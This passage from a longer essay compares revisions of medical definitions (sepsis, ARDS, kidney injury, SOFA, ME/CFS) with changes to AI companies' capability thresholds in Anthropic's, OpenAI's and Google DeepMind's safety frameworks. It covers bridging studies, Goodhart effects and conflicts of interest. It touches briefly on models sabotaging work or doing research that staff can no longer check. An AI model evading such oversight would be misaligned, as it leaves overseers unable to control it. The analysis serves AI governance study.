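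| | 2007 (AKIN) | Adds a smaller rise, but allows only 48 hours | Patients with even small rises died more often |
| | 2012 (KDIGO) | Accepts a small rise in 48 hours or a 50% rise in a week | Each earlier version missed patients the other caught |

The 2007 revision of the definition of acute kidney injury shows that a change meant to catch more patients can also exclude some who were caught before. Joannidis, Metnitz and colleagues (2009) applied the original 2004 criteria and the 2007 criteria to the same intensive care patients in *Acute kidney injury in critically ill patients classified by AKIN versus RIFLE using the SAPS 3 database*. The 2004 criteria missed 9 percent of the cases that the 2007 criteria caught, but the 2007 criteria missed 27 percent of those that the 2004 criteria caught. The 2007 panel had lowered one threshold but also shortened the time limit, which excluded patients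 whose kidneys failed slowly.

The latest ARDS revision followed a change in treatment. The 2012 definition required a minimum pressure from a ventilator, so patients who did not receive positive pressure could not be diagnosed with ARDS, however ill they were. *The impact of the new acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) criteria* explains that this became a problem during the pandemic, when many patients received fast-flowing oxygen through the nose instead. The 2024 definition also accepts nasal oxygen at a flow of at least 30 litres a minute. According to *Broadening the Berlin definition of ARDS to patients receiving high-flow nasal oxygen*, experts had proposed that figure because the treatment's benefits appear at this rate and the flow may create some of the pressure that a ventilator would.

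The new definition also lets hospitals use a fingertip oxygen sensor instead of a blood sample. *Old and New Definitions of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* reports from large validation studies that a ratio of 315 on the sensor corresponds to the old cut-off of 300. This is a careful change because it keeps the cut-off in about the same place while letting more hospitals apply it.

*Newly Proposed Diagnostic Criteria for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Liufu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects to basing a diagnosis on treatment. Under the flow rule, a patient on 30 litres a minute can have ARDS, while an equally sick patient on 25 may not. AI thresholds have a similar problem when they depend on a company's safeguards as well as on what the model can do.

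### Why leaving the wording alone doesn't work

The SOFA score, on which the current sepsis definition depends, became less consistent because nobody updated it for almost 30 years. European specialists drafted it at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. Part of the score depends on which drugs and machines a patient needs, and over those decades doctors stopped using low-dose dopamine and made more use of breathing support without a tube, according to *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?*. Two equally sick patients, one in 1996 and one in 2024, could therefore get different scores if their doctors treated them differently.

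Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues say in *Rationale and Methodological Approach* that these changes in treatment, and changes in how patients fared, were the reason for a new version, SOFA-2. A Delphi panel drafted it. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) tested the draft on patients from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. They had hoped to add scores for the gut and the immune system but left both out. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* explains that the gut score did not predict death well enough and the immune score did not capture immune failure convincingly.

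An AI threshold can drift in the same way if it compares a model with whatever other tools are available at the time.

### When the averages improve and nobody is better off

Moving a diagnostic threshold changes how many people count as cases. It can also make average outcomes look better on both sides of the threshold without helping anyone. Suppose a hospital has four groups of 100 patients, and 2, 10, 30 and 50 of them die. At first only the two sickest groups count as having the condition. A panel then lowers the threshold to include the group with 10 deaths. The death rate falls from 40% to 30% among patients counted as having the condition and from 6% to 2% among the rest, although the same number of patients die.

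| | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 300 |
| Death rate with the condition | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% |
| Death rate without the condition | 12 ÷ 200 = 6% | 2 ÷ 100 = 2% |
| Total deaths | 92 | 92 |

Widening the definition of a disease can lower the average severity of illness in both the healthy and the sick groups, because the people reclassified are sicker than most of the first group and less sick than most of the second. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) found this effect in lung cancer and named it the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. Newer scans had revealed small tumours that had spread unnoticed, so doctors assigned those patients to a more advanced stage, and survival seemed to improve within each stage. When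 the researchers classified patients by their symptoms instead, most of the improvement disappeared.

Raising the threshold for a diagnosis makes average outcomes worse both for patients who meet it and for those who don't, because the patients who are reclassified are healthier than the group they leave and sicker than the group they join. The 2016 sepsis panel dropped the category "severe sepsis" and reserved "sepsis" for patients with failing organs. A hospital that switched definitions could see its death rate for "sepsis" jump with no change in its care.

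A company that lowered its threshold for cyber ability would restrict some weaker models that it had previously left unrestricted. If weaker models cause fewer incidents, the company could then report fewer incidents per model in both the restricted and unrestricted groups, even if attackers did exactly as much damage as before. Readers of such figures need to know which version of the threshold each year's count used.

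### Applying both versions to the same cases

A bridging study applies the old and new definitions to the same patients, so any difference in the results comes from the wording, not the patients. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) compared the two definitions across 134,528 intensive care admissions in 15 Japanese hospitals.

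The mean score on the first day was similar under both versions, at 5.64 under the old one and 5.81 under the new one. But judging by the size of the groups that the researchers matched, the two versions differed by at least two points for nearly a quarter of the patients, and possibly more, with some scoring higher under the new version and others lower. Some of these differences would cancel out, because the sepsis definition counts a rise of two points from the patient's usual level. Switching versions could still change many diagnoses without a vote by any sepsis panel.

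The researchers then compared patients who had the same score under one version but different scores under the other. The table shows how many died in intensive care.

| | New score at least 2 points lower | Less than 2 points apart | New score at least 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with matching new scores | 9.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Patients with matching old scores | 3.4% | 5.0% | 9.5% |

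In the top row, patients whom the new version rates as equally ill died at quite different rates, and those with higher old scores died most often. The bottom row shows the same pattern with the versions swapped, so each version contains information that the other lacks. This is common when two imperfect measures track the same thing, and it does not show which version is better. The new version predicted death across all patients slightly better in its developers' data, with an area under the curve of 0.79 compared with 0.77.

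AI companies could run bridging studies more easily than hospitals because they can retest an old model exactly as it was. When a company replaces a test, it could run the old and new tests on its last ten models. If models that scored near the old cut-off of 80 percent averaged 35 percent on the new test, 35 percent would be a sensible starting point for the new cut-off.

Evaluators would have to build the replacement test while the old one still separates one model from another, because the ranges of ability the two tests measure must overlap. If every recent model scores 98 percent on the old test and every older model scores zero on the new one, evaluators can't tell which new score matches the old cut-off.

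### How Anthropic changed its research threshold

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history because the company publishes past versions and a list of changes. Anthropic has worded its threshold for automated AI research five different ways since 2024.

| Date | Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | No research threshold, but one for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own |
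| October 2024 | 2.0 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The same doubling, explicitly of progress and not of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | A doubling compared with both the expected pace and the fastest past pace, without much help from AI |

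In 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold for self-copying models into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought this ability required stronger safeguards at the level it had first considered. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance because, it said, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, it required a case for why a model was far enough below each threshold.

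Some of these changes followed lapses. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some tests named in the policy, and had not designed one set of tests to check the required safety buffer. The new version extended the testing interval from three months to six and removed the fixed buffer. The company judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and a rushed test every three months may well be worse than a careful one every six. Still, a company that relaxes its own standard after missing it needs to give outsiders good reasons.

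In an online discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter pointed out that the chief executive, who would make the decisions, has a strong incentive to release models. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executive's role was to approve or reject a written case that a model fell below the threshold. The reply is fair about the old policy, but it does not resolve the conflict of interest.

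The February 2026 change deserves the most scrutiny because of its timing. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much more demanding one. A suspicious reader could conclude that the company had raised the threshold just before a model reached it.

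The evidence also supports a more charitable interpretation. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one that same day. The current policy has a separate threshold for models in a position to commit sabotage, which covers much of what the entry-level threshold was for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was also a complete rewrite, mainly because, the company says, one developer can't keep the total risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions. That is a reason to change what the company promises to do at a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold itself should be higher.

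The April revision may have been larger than it looks. Readers had pointed out that "compress two years of progress into a single year" could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said the policy had not changed significantly. But Cotra estimates that AI may now have to make researchers about ten times faster to keep progress at double its old pace, partly because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic may always have meant this higher bar, but for anyone who had assumed the second meaning, the threshold rose about fivefold on that estimate.

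### The cyber threshold that never arrived

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to include a cyber category. As Anterola and colleagues recount, it said that automating sophisticated attacks could pose serious risks but that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category in Version 3.0 without settling where the threshold lay, less than two months before it held back Claude Mythos Preview.

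In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber out of the main threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. A deferred threshold is easy to drop because nobody has to justify removing a number that was never set. Medical panels also postpone difficult questions. The SOFA-2 group left out the gut and the immune system, but it published its reasons.

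### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The first version had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, and the second kept only High and Critical, the two levels that require safeguards. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework, and said it would handle it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

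Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had dropped a commitment to test specially trained versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes. On the clause about competitors, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raise a broader concern in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warning that if several companies judge their risks relative to one another, they could all weaken their standards together. OpenAI's use of fewer levels is easier to defend, because a level that changes nothing gives evaluators another boundary to argue about.

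Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, when it added a lower tier. The February 2025 version had a cyber level for models that cut the cost of major attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". That spring, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for this level, but not the level itself. In September, the company replaced the tenfold reduction with a requirement that the model help attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

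Google said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. Cost was an imperfect measure because a cheap attack may do little damage. But evaluators could try to estimate a tenfold saving, whereas the new wording, "severe scale", has no number. Anterola and colleagues note that Google's new definition depends on harm while OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, so a model could meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold.

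Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They recommend change logs that give reasons, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic already publishes a change log, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on thresholds that changed since the previous report. Readers still can't tell from a list of changes which models would have received a different verdict.

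### Eight questions to ask before changing a definition

Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017) wrote an eight-question checklist for medical panels in *Guidance for Modifying the Definition of Diseases*. They were concerned that panels often widened definitions without working out how many more people would become patients or whether those people would benefit. The table applies the checklist to Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its research threshold.

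| Question | Answer for the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| What is different? | If AI only keeps a slowing pace steady, the threshold is clearly not met |
| How many cases change? | Anthropic gives no figure |
| What prompted the change? | An unclear case that came up in discussion |
| Does the new version predict outcomes better? | Nobody can check yet. Anthropic argues that a steady pace may simply continue instead of accelerating |
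| Is it precise, and do different people get the same result? | Nobody has tested it. Evaluators must now estimate two baselines |
| What is the extra benefit? | Fewer false alarms when progress is not speeding up |
| What is the extra harm? | A later warning if AI does most of the research while the overall pace stays flat |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | The list of changes does not weigh them |

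Anthropic explained clearly what it had changed and why, which is more than many medical panels did before the checklist. The questions it left unanswered are about the consequences of the change. It could easily have answered the second question by listing its recent models with the verdict under each wording. The models were close enough to the threshold for the wording to matter. METR later thought it plausible that the models of July 15, a week after the revision took effect, had crossed the threshold, although most of its relevant researchers leaned toward thinking they had not.

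If the overall pace of research stayed flat, AI could take over most of a company's research without meeting either the doubling rule or the rule about replacing every researcher. Staff might already struggle to check what the models were doing by then. A narrower definition can also delay the outside review that depends on this threshold.

Doust and colleagues worried mainly about panels that widen disease definitions. AI companies have more reason to narrow theirs. An AI version of the checklist would therefore start with the question about harm, reworded to cover what happens to a dangerous model that the new definition leaves out.

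### A decade or a few months

Revisions to the definitions of sepsis, ARDS and kidney injury, and to the SOFA score, came between 3 and 29 years apart, about 13 years on average. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, about one every four months, although not every version changed a threshold.

Tests also stop being useful quickly. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that top models score too high to be told apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. If a threshold names a particular test and the panel revising it meets once a decade, the threshold would be useless for most of that time.

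A panel could set a different schedule for each part of a definition. The concept, such as "helps a novice make a biological weapon", could stay the same for years. The cut-off, such as doubling a novice's chance of success, could change only at a scheduled review. A technical group could replace the tests whenever they saturated, provided it published a bridging study each time. The definition of sepsis is already managed roughly this way, with one group defining the condition and another maintaining the organ score. The bridging study is essential because a new test can leave the average unchanged while changing the results for many individual cases, as the Japanese results show.

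The sepsis panel also numbered its definition, Sepsis-3, partly to signal that further revisions would follow. A verdict on an AI model should likewise name the version of the threshold definition it used, as in "not crossed under version 3.4", so that readers know which definition was applied.

### Who can move the line, and when

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's oversight trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. The procedure does not prevent the company from changing the policy while a model is in testing.

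California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's technology department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. In Europe, the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without passing a new law. These clauses keep a definition from going 30 years without review, but SB 53 leaves the content of the thresholds to the developers. It may even give them a reason to loosen their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer faces fines of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and it can avoid a fine by changing a commitment before breaking it.

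A fixed review date makes it harder to choose a convenient moment. For AI, once every six or twelve months would be realistic. Some events should also trigger an early review:

- The best models approach the top score on a test that the threshold relies on.
- A model rated below the threshold takes part in a serious incident.
- Separate evaluators reach different verdicts on the same evidence.
- The wording, read literally, covers models that nobody thinks are dangerous.

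The last of these happened with Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold in spring 2026. The company fixed the wording within weeks, and an annual review would have been too slow.

A threshold is hardest to revise when a model is about to cross it. A reasonable rule could apply a stricter version at once but start a looser one only with the next model, so any model already in testing would still have to meet the old version. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have rewritten its research threshold in February 2026, but a model already in testing would also have faced the old entry-level standard.

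With such a delay, a drafting error could impose months of unnecessary safeguards, as the literal reading of the novel-weapons threshold might have done. An outside reviewer could waive the delay after confirming that the new wording only corrects a mistake. Anthropic's trust already approves the company's choice of outside reviewers, so letting it veto looser thresholds would extend its role only modestly.

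Some revisions make a definition stricter in one respect and looser in another. A new cyber threshold might count fewer kinds of attack but require a lower success rate for each. The company would then have to apply both versions to the model and use the more cautious verdict until the next scheduled review.

Anthropic may soon face such a decision. On November 10 it disclosed that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, so it had not rewritten the threshold in the three weeks after the disclosure. In the policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. If it adds them, it could publish the verdicts on its recent models under both the old and new wording.

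## How definitions made by committee go wrong

A company that sets its own capability threshold has an interest in how high it is. Many of the specialists who define diseases also have an interest in the definitions, as do the hospitals that report cases and the insurers that pay for them. Medicine has a long record of how such interests affect definitions.

### Panels with an interest in the answer

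Expert panels tend to widen disease definitions. In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (2013), Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues examined 16 publications in which American and international panels had changed the definitions of 14 common conditions. Ten of the publications widened a definition, one narrowed a definition, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels lowered a cut-off or adopted a more sensitive test. Others created a "pre-disease" such as pre-hypertension, which covers people whose blood pressure had counted as normal. None of the panels rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do.

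On the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75 percent of members had financial ties to industry, typically to seven companies each. Three makers of blood pressure drugs each had ties to 8 of the 11 people who created the diagnosis of pre-hypertension.

Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that the money widened the definitions, and their figures give the idea little support. Of the five panels with the highest listed share of members with ties, only one clearly widened its definition, and one narrowed it. The three panels on which about half the members had ties all widened theirs, including the panel that wrote the 2010 criteria for rheumatoid arthritis.

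There are too few panels here to settle the matter, but much of the widening may have a simpler explanation. Specialists regularly see patients whom the old definition missed and seldom see people harmed by a needless label, so even a panel with no ties might widen a definition.

Widening a definition can also be right. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* gives the example of high blood pressure, where an early diagnosis can lead people to change their habits or take medicine before they become ill. The mistake is widening a definition without counting how many people it will affect. In 1999 Schwartz and Woloshin estimated that new definitions of diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and overweight would together label 75 percent of American adults as diseased.

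A drug company gains when more people count as ill, whereas an AI developer usually gains when fewer models count as dangerous. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey thought companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Anthropic publicly described its research speed-up as "less than" two when its private figures implied 1.97. That description was accurate, but it could lead readers to think the speed-up was smaller than it was.

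Some interests favor low thresholds, though. A firm that sells safety audits earns more if thresholds are low, and researchers who have built their careers on studying a danger may be slow to conclude that it is small. Even a developer may sometimes benefit when its model crosses a threshold, because the crossing makes the model look impressive.

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. It proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Medicine's experience suggests that such rules need enforcement. In 2009 and 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, recommended keeping most people with conflicts of interest off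 guideline panels. The average share of members with ties was 74 percent on panels that published before 2012 and 76 percent on those that published in 2012.

### SEP-1: when a definition decides payment

In October 2015 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began to require hospitals to report how often they followed a set of steps for treating severe sepsis. Under this measure, called SEP-1, staff have three hours to:

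- measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen
- take blood cultures
- give broad-spectrum antibiotics
- give a large volume of fluid, if the patient's blood pressure is low or lactate is high

SEP-1 identifies patients by the 1991 approach, which requires an infection, at least two of the four signs, and a failing organ. Four months after it took effect, the third sepsis panel abandoned the four signs. Medicare refused to follow. Its reasons, as Pinson (2016) summarises them in *CMS responds to new sepsis-3 definition*, were that SEP-1 had been developed over more than eight years, hospitals understood its definitions, and the new ones needed "extensive real-world field testing". Medicare also feared that the new definitions would lead doctors to diagnose sepsis later. According to RACmonitor's *Sepsis at the Intersection*, the panel replied that the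 studies Medicare had cited all involved patients with failing organs, who would still count as having sepsis under the new definition.

Medicare's point about testing was reasonable, since a payer can't rewrite its rules each time a panel publishes a definition. But it kept using signs that doctors had criticised for years. Carmel and Jacobi recount that one intensive care specialist wrote in 1997 that these signs were so common on the ward that they had "no clinical implications".

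Hospitals now have to work with two sets of terms for sepsis. If a doctor writes "sepsis with acute sepsis-related organ dysfunction", the billing staff can record severe sepsis, but the reviewer for SEP-1 can't accept the phrase and has to search the chart for Medicare's criteria. RACmonitor's *The CDC is Proposing Changes to Sepsis Coding; Make Your Voice Heard* describes this mismatch. Reviewers also often disagree about when the three-hour clock started, and therefore about when the deadline fell.

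*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the measure saved lives, using data on 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals from the two years before SEP-1 and the two years after. The study applied the same clinical criteria to every record, so that hospitals could not appear to improve just by diagnosing milder cases.

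| Patients with suspected sepsis | Before SEP-1 | After SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Had lactate measured within 24 hours | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| Died in hospital | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Went to a hospice | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Died in hospital or went to a hospice | 20.3% | 20.4% |

Lactate testing was already rising and jumped when the measure began. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, so a hospital that counted only those deaths could have reported progress. The fall disappears when the count includes patients who left the hospital to die elsewhere. A blood test is one of the easiest steps for a hospital to add, but it helps the patient only if it changes the treatment.

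SEP-1 has serious defenders. In Medicare's own analysis, cited in The Hospitalist, 22.2 percent of patients died when staff completed every step, compared with 26.3 percent when they did not. That gap may partly reflect which patients got full treatment, because the steps are easier to follow when the sepsis is obvious. *CMS Measure Stewards' Assessment of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's Position* (Townsend, Rivers and Duseja, 2020) argues that critics have not proved that SEP-1 increased unnecessary antibiotic use, and that nobody has shown it is safe to delay treatment for more tests. New York also required hospitals to adopt sepsis treatment protocols and publish their results, and deaths then fell more than in similar states. But New York hospitals also reported many more cases, so some of the fall may have come from counting milder ones.

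Compliance can rise without much change in treatment, as a recent trial shows. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 66 emergency doctors in San Diego were randomly assigned to receive either the usual feedback or emails sent promptly about each of their sepsis cases, based on a language model's review of the chart. Compliance was 82.9 percent with the emails and 70.1 percent without. The biggest difference was in the fluid step, which 13.2 percent of cases failed without the emails and 1.7 percent with them. Doctors can pass that step by giving the fluid or by writing down a good reason for giving less, so some of the gain may be better paperwork. Deaths did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to detect a modest difference.

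The hospitals still had good reason to want the higher score, because SEP-1 now affects what Medicare pays them. Medical societies have asked for a measure based on deaths instead, according to SHEA's *New Recommendations to Improve Sepsis Outcomes*. CDC's *A New Chapter in Improving Sepsis Programs and Optimizing Patient Care Nationwide* describes new sepsis measures the agency has drawn up for Medicare to consider. Medicare has also adopted a measure of readmissions after sepsis, which will affect payments after an extra year, according to the American Hospital Association.

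Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and finds the same pattern in AI, where test scores can improve while the ability or safety they are meant to measure remains uncertain. One of the studies found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer distinguished well between the best models.

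An AI version of SEP-1 would be a law that required certain tests and safeguards for any model above a threshold and fined companies for missing steps. Companies would probably complete the steps, and an auditor who checked only the paperwork would see compliance rise, as Medicare did. To learn whether the danger had fallen, the auditor would need separate evidence, such as results from outside testers who tried to get past the safeguards.

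### Pneumonia that vanished from the reports

Patients on a ventilator often develop pneumonia, and hospitals can prevent some of these infections. Legislators and consumer groups therefore pressed hospitals to publish their pneumonia rates. According to Anesthesiology News, the rates that hospitals reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then fell by 79 percent between 2006 and 2012.

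Metersky and colleagues checked this against the charts of 1,856 older Medicare patients who had spent at least two days on a ventilator. Relias Media's *Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia Rates Might Not Have Dropped, After All* (2016) reports that they found pneumonia in 10.8 percent of patients in 2005–2006 and 9.7 percent in 2012–2013. A fall of 79 percent would have brought the rate down to about 2.3 percent. The audit covered particular groups of patients, while the CDC's figures covered whole intensive care units, so the two should not match exactly, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

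Metersky thought the most likely cause was bias in what hospitals reported, and Robbins, who edits a journal of lung and intensive care medicine, pointed to Medicare's financial incentives for low rates. Hospitals could have underreported cases without lying, because the definition was open to interpretation. It required signs on an X-ray, signs of general illness such as fever, and at least two signs in the lungs, such as a change in secretions. *Multicenter Evaluation of a Novel Surveillance Paradigm for Complications of Mechanical Ventilation* notes that observers often disagreed about whether a patient met the definition, and that autopsies showed many patients who met it had something else.

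Suppose reviewers became somewhat stricter about all three requirements, so that each one admitted only 60 percent of the cases it used to. If the three judgements were independent, the share of cases left would be:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

Reported pneumonia would fall by 78 percent without any change in patients' lungs. Each decision could be defensible because the X-ray was doubtful. *Comparison between a clinical diagnosis method and the surveillance technique* cites a study in which the pneumonia rate in the same patients ranged from 4 to 42 percent, depending on the criteria. It also cites evidence that antibiotic use had not fallen along with reported cases, which suggests doctors were still treating pneumonia that they no longer reported.

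Public reporting may have improved care in some hospitals, and the audit can't rule out a small real decline. The CDC responded in 2013 by changing its surveillance definition for adults. The new definition starts from a lasting rise in the oxygen or pressure a patient needs from the ventilator, which staff can read from the machine's records. Doctors can still influence the count through the settings they choose, but less easily than before.

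AI thresholds contain several terms that are open to interpretation. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons only if its help is significant, the person it helps has a basic technical background, and the weapon could do catastrophic damage. A company that gave itself the benefit of the doubt on each point could judge most borderline models to be below the threshold without making any single decision that was indefensible. There is no evidence that a company has done this systematically. An outside team could check by rejudging a sample of the company's cases, as Metersky and colleagues did with the charts.

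### Twenty-five definitions of one illness

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME/CFS), causes long-lasting exhaustion and often gets worse after exertion. Its cause is unknown, and no laboratory test can confirm it. *Review of case definitions for myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS)* (Lim and Son, 2020) counts 25 sets of criteria since 1986.

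The choice of definition changes how common the illness appears to be. *Prevalence of myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) in three regions of England* applied three definitions to the same population of 143,000 adults:

| Definition | Share of adults | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, 1994 | 0.19% | 270 |
| Canadian | 0.11% | 160 |
| Epidemiological | 0.03% | 40 |

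Published prevalence estimates range from 0.01 to 7.62 percent across countries and methods, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the prevalence of chronic fatigue syndrome/myalgic encephalomyelitis*. A treatment that works in a trial under one definition may fail under another because the patients are different. *A Cross-National Comparison of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* warns that these differences also make findings about causes hard to replicate.

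New definitions kept appearing because any group unhappy with the existing ones could publish its own, and no organization could retire the old ones. Even the Institute of Medicine's definition has been added to the others instead of replacing them. *Outcomes of ME/CFS following infectious mononucleosis*, published in 2026, still applies three definitions. It classes students who meet only one as moderate cases and those who meet more than one as severe.

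Having several definitions has some value while the cause is unknown. If one committee had imposed a single definition in 1986 and chosen the wrong symptoms, researchers might have spent decades studying the wrong patients. Studies can limit the harm from competing definitions by applying them all to the same people, as the English study did with its three, so that readers can convert between them.

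AI companies could do the same, since no regulator has chosen among their differently worded thresholds. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published whether every new model crossed each of the three companies' thresholds, outsiders could compare the models without waiting for a common standard. They would also notice if a company's models always crossed the other two companies' thresholds but not its own.

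### Grief and depression: a vote on an open question

Until 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual usually ruled out a diagnosis of major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death, unless the person had signs such as suicidal thoughts or severe impairment. The fifth edition, DSM-5, removed this exception for grief, so a doctor could diagnose depression two weeks after a death.

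The working group considered the exception unjustified. Kenneth Kendler and two colleagues had reported in 2008 that depression after a death closely resembled depression after other painful events, such as divorce or losing a job. It seemed arbitrary to diagnose depression after a divorce but not after a death, and a doctor who withheld the diagnosis might leave someone at risk of suicide untreated.

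Jerome Wakefield and colleagues had found much the same resemblance in 2007 but drawn the opposite conclusion. They argued that if ordinary grief is not an illness, a similar reaction to divorce may not be one either, so the manual's exception should be extended to other losses. The resemblance is a reason to treat all losses alike, but it doesn't settle whether to extend the exception or remove it. That choice depends on how the patients fare, and the two sides interpret the evidence on this differently. It also depends on whether it is worse to medicate grief or to miss depression.

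The association's trustees approved the new manual in December 2012, which settled the wording but didn't resolve the disagreement. Critics could also point to the working group's industry ties. Moynihan and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 members had such ties, and that Pfizer and Eli Lilly, which sold drugs for depression, each had ties to five members. As with the other panels, this doesn't show that the ties affected the decision.

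As a compromise, the panel added a note saying that doctors should use their judgement to distinguish grief from depression. This made the change easier to accept, but it left the hardest decision to individual clinicians, who already agreed poorly on when to diagnose depression.

"Significantly" has the same effect in AI thresholds. Everyone can agree that a model should not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, because each person can have a different number in mind. A panel that voted on the number could make the opposite mistake and present an open question as settled. Nine experts might vote unanimously that today's models double a novice's chances in the laboratory, but the question would remain open, because the results of Hong and colleagues' trial are compatible with both a slight hindrance and a doubling. The panel could publish the vote as a provisional choice,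 along with the dissenters' objections and the trial result that would make it reconsider.

### Cut-offs that outlive their reasons

SEP-1 still uses the four signs from 1991 to help decide which patients it covers, ten years after the sepsis panel dropped them. Once payments, software and staff training depend on a definition, changing it is expensive, and the people who could change it have other priorities.

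Compute thresholds have aged faster. The European Union's line of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations was roughly the scale of the largest models when lawmakers agreed on it in December 2023. Anthropic's worked example of normal progress has algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would take far fewer three years later:

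10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>

A developer could now build an equally capable model with less than a twenty-fifth of the computation that triggers the rule. In the same example, developers use three times as much compute each year, so the largest models would by now use 27 times the threshold. The threshold therefore misses a growing number of models as capable as those it was written for, and it also covers a growing number that are far from the frontier.

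Developers can also improve a model without using more training compute, for instance by letting it work longer on each answer. Some of the experts Schuett and colleagues consulted said that compute thresholds can be gamed and would probably soon become ineffective.

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had made the American figure of 10<sup>26</sup> prominent, but California adopted the same figure in SB 53 that September.

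Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, because a false alarm at that stage does little harm. The experts in the survey widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but the threshold has no end date. If a threshold had one, someone would have to justify renewing it or let it lapse.

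### Rules against judgement

These cases support a more general objection to written definitions, which is that a precise but misplaced rule makes everyone err in the same direction, and its precision discourages people from questioning it. A good doctor can see that a patient with a failing heart should not get a large volume of fluid, even if the protocol requires it. In Lindner and colleagues' study, German physicians agreed almost perfectly on who had sepsis without written instructions. Perhaps AI companies should therefore rely on experienced evaluators and leave the thresholds loose.

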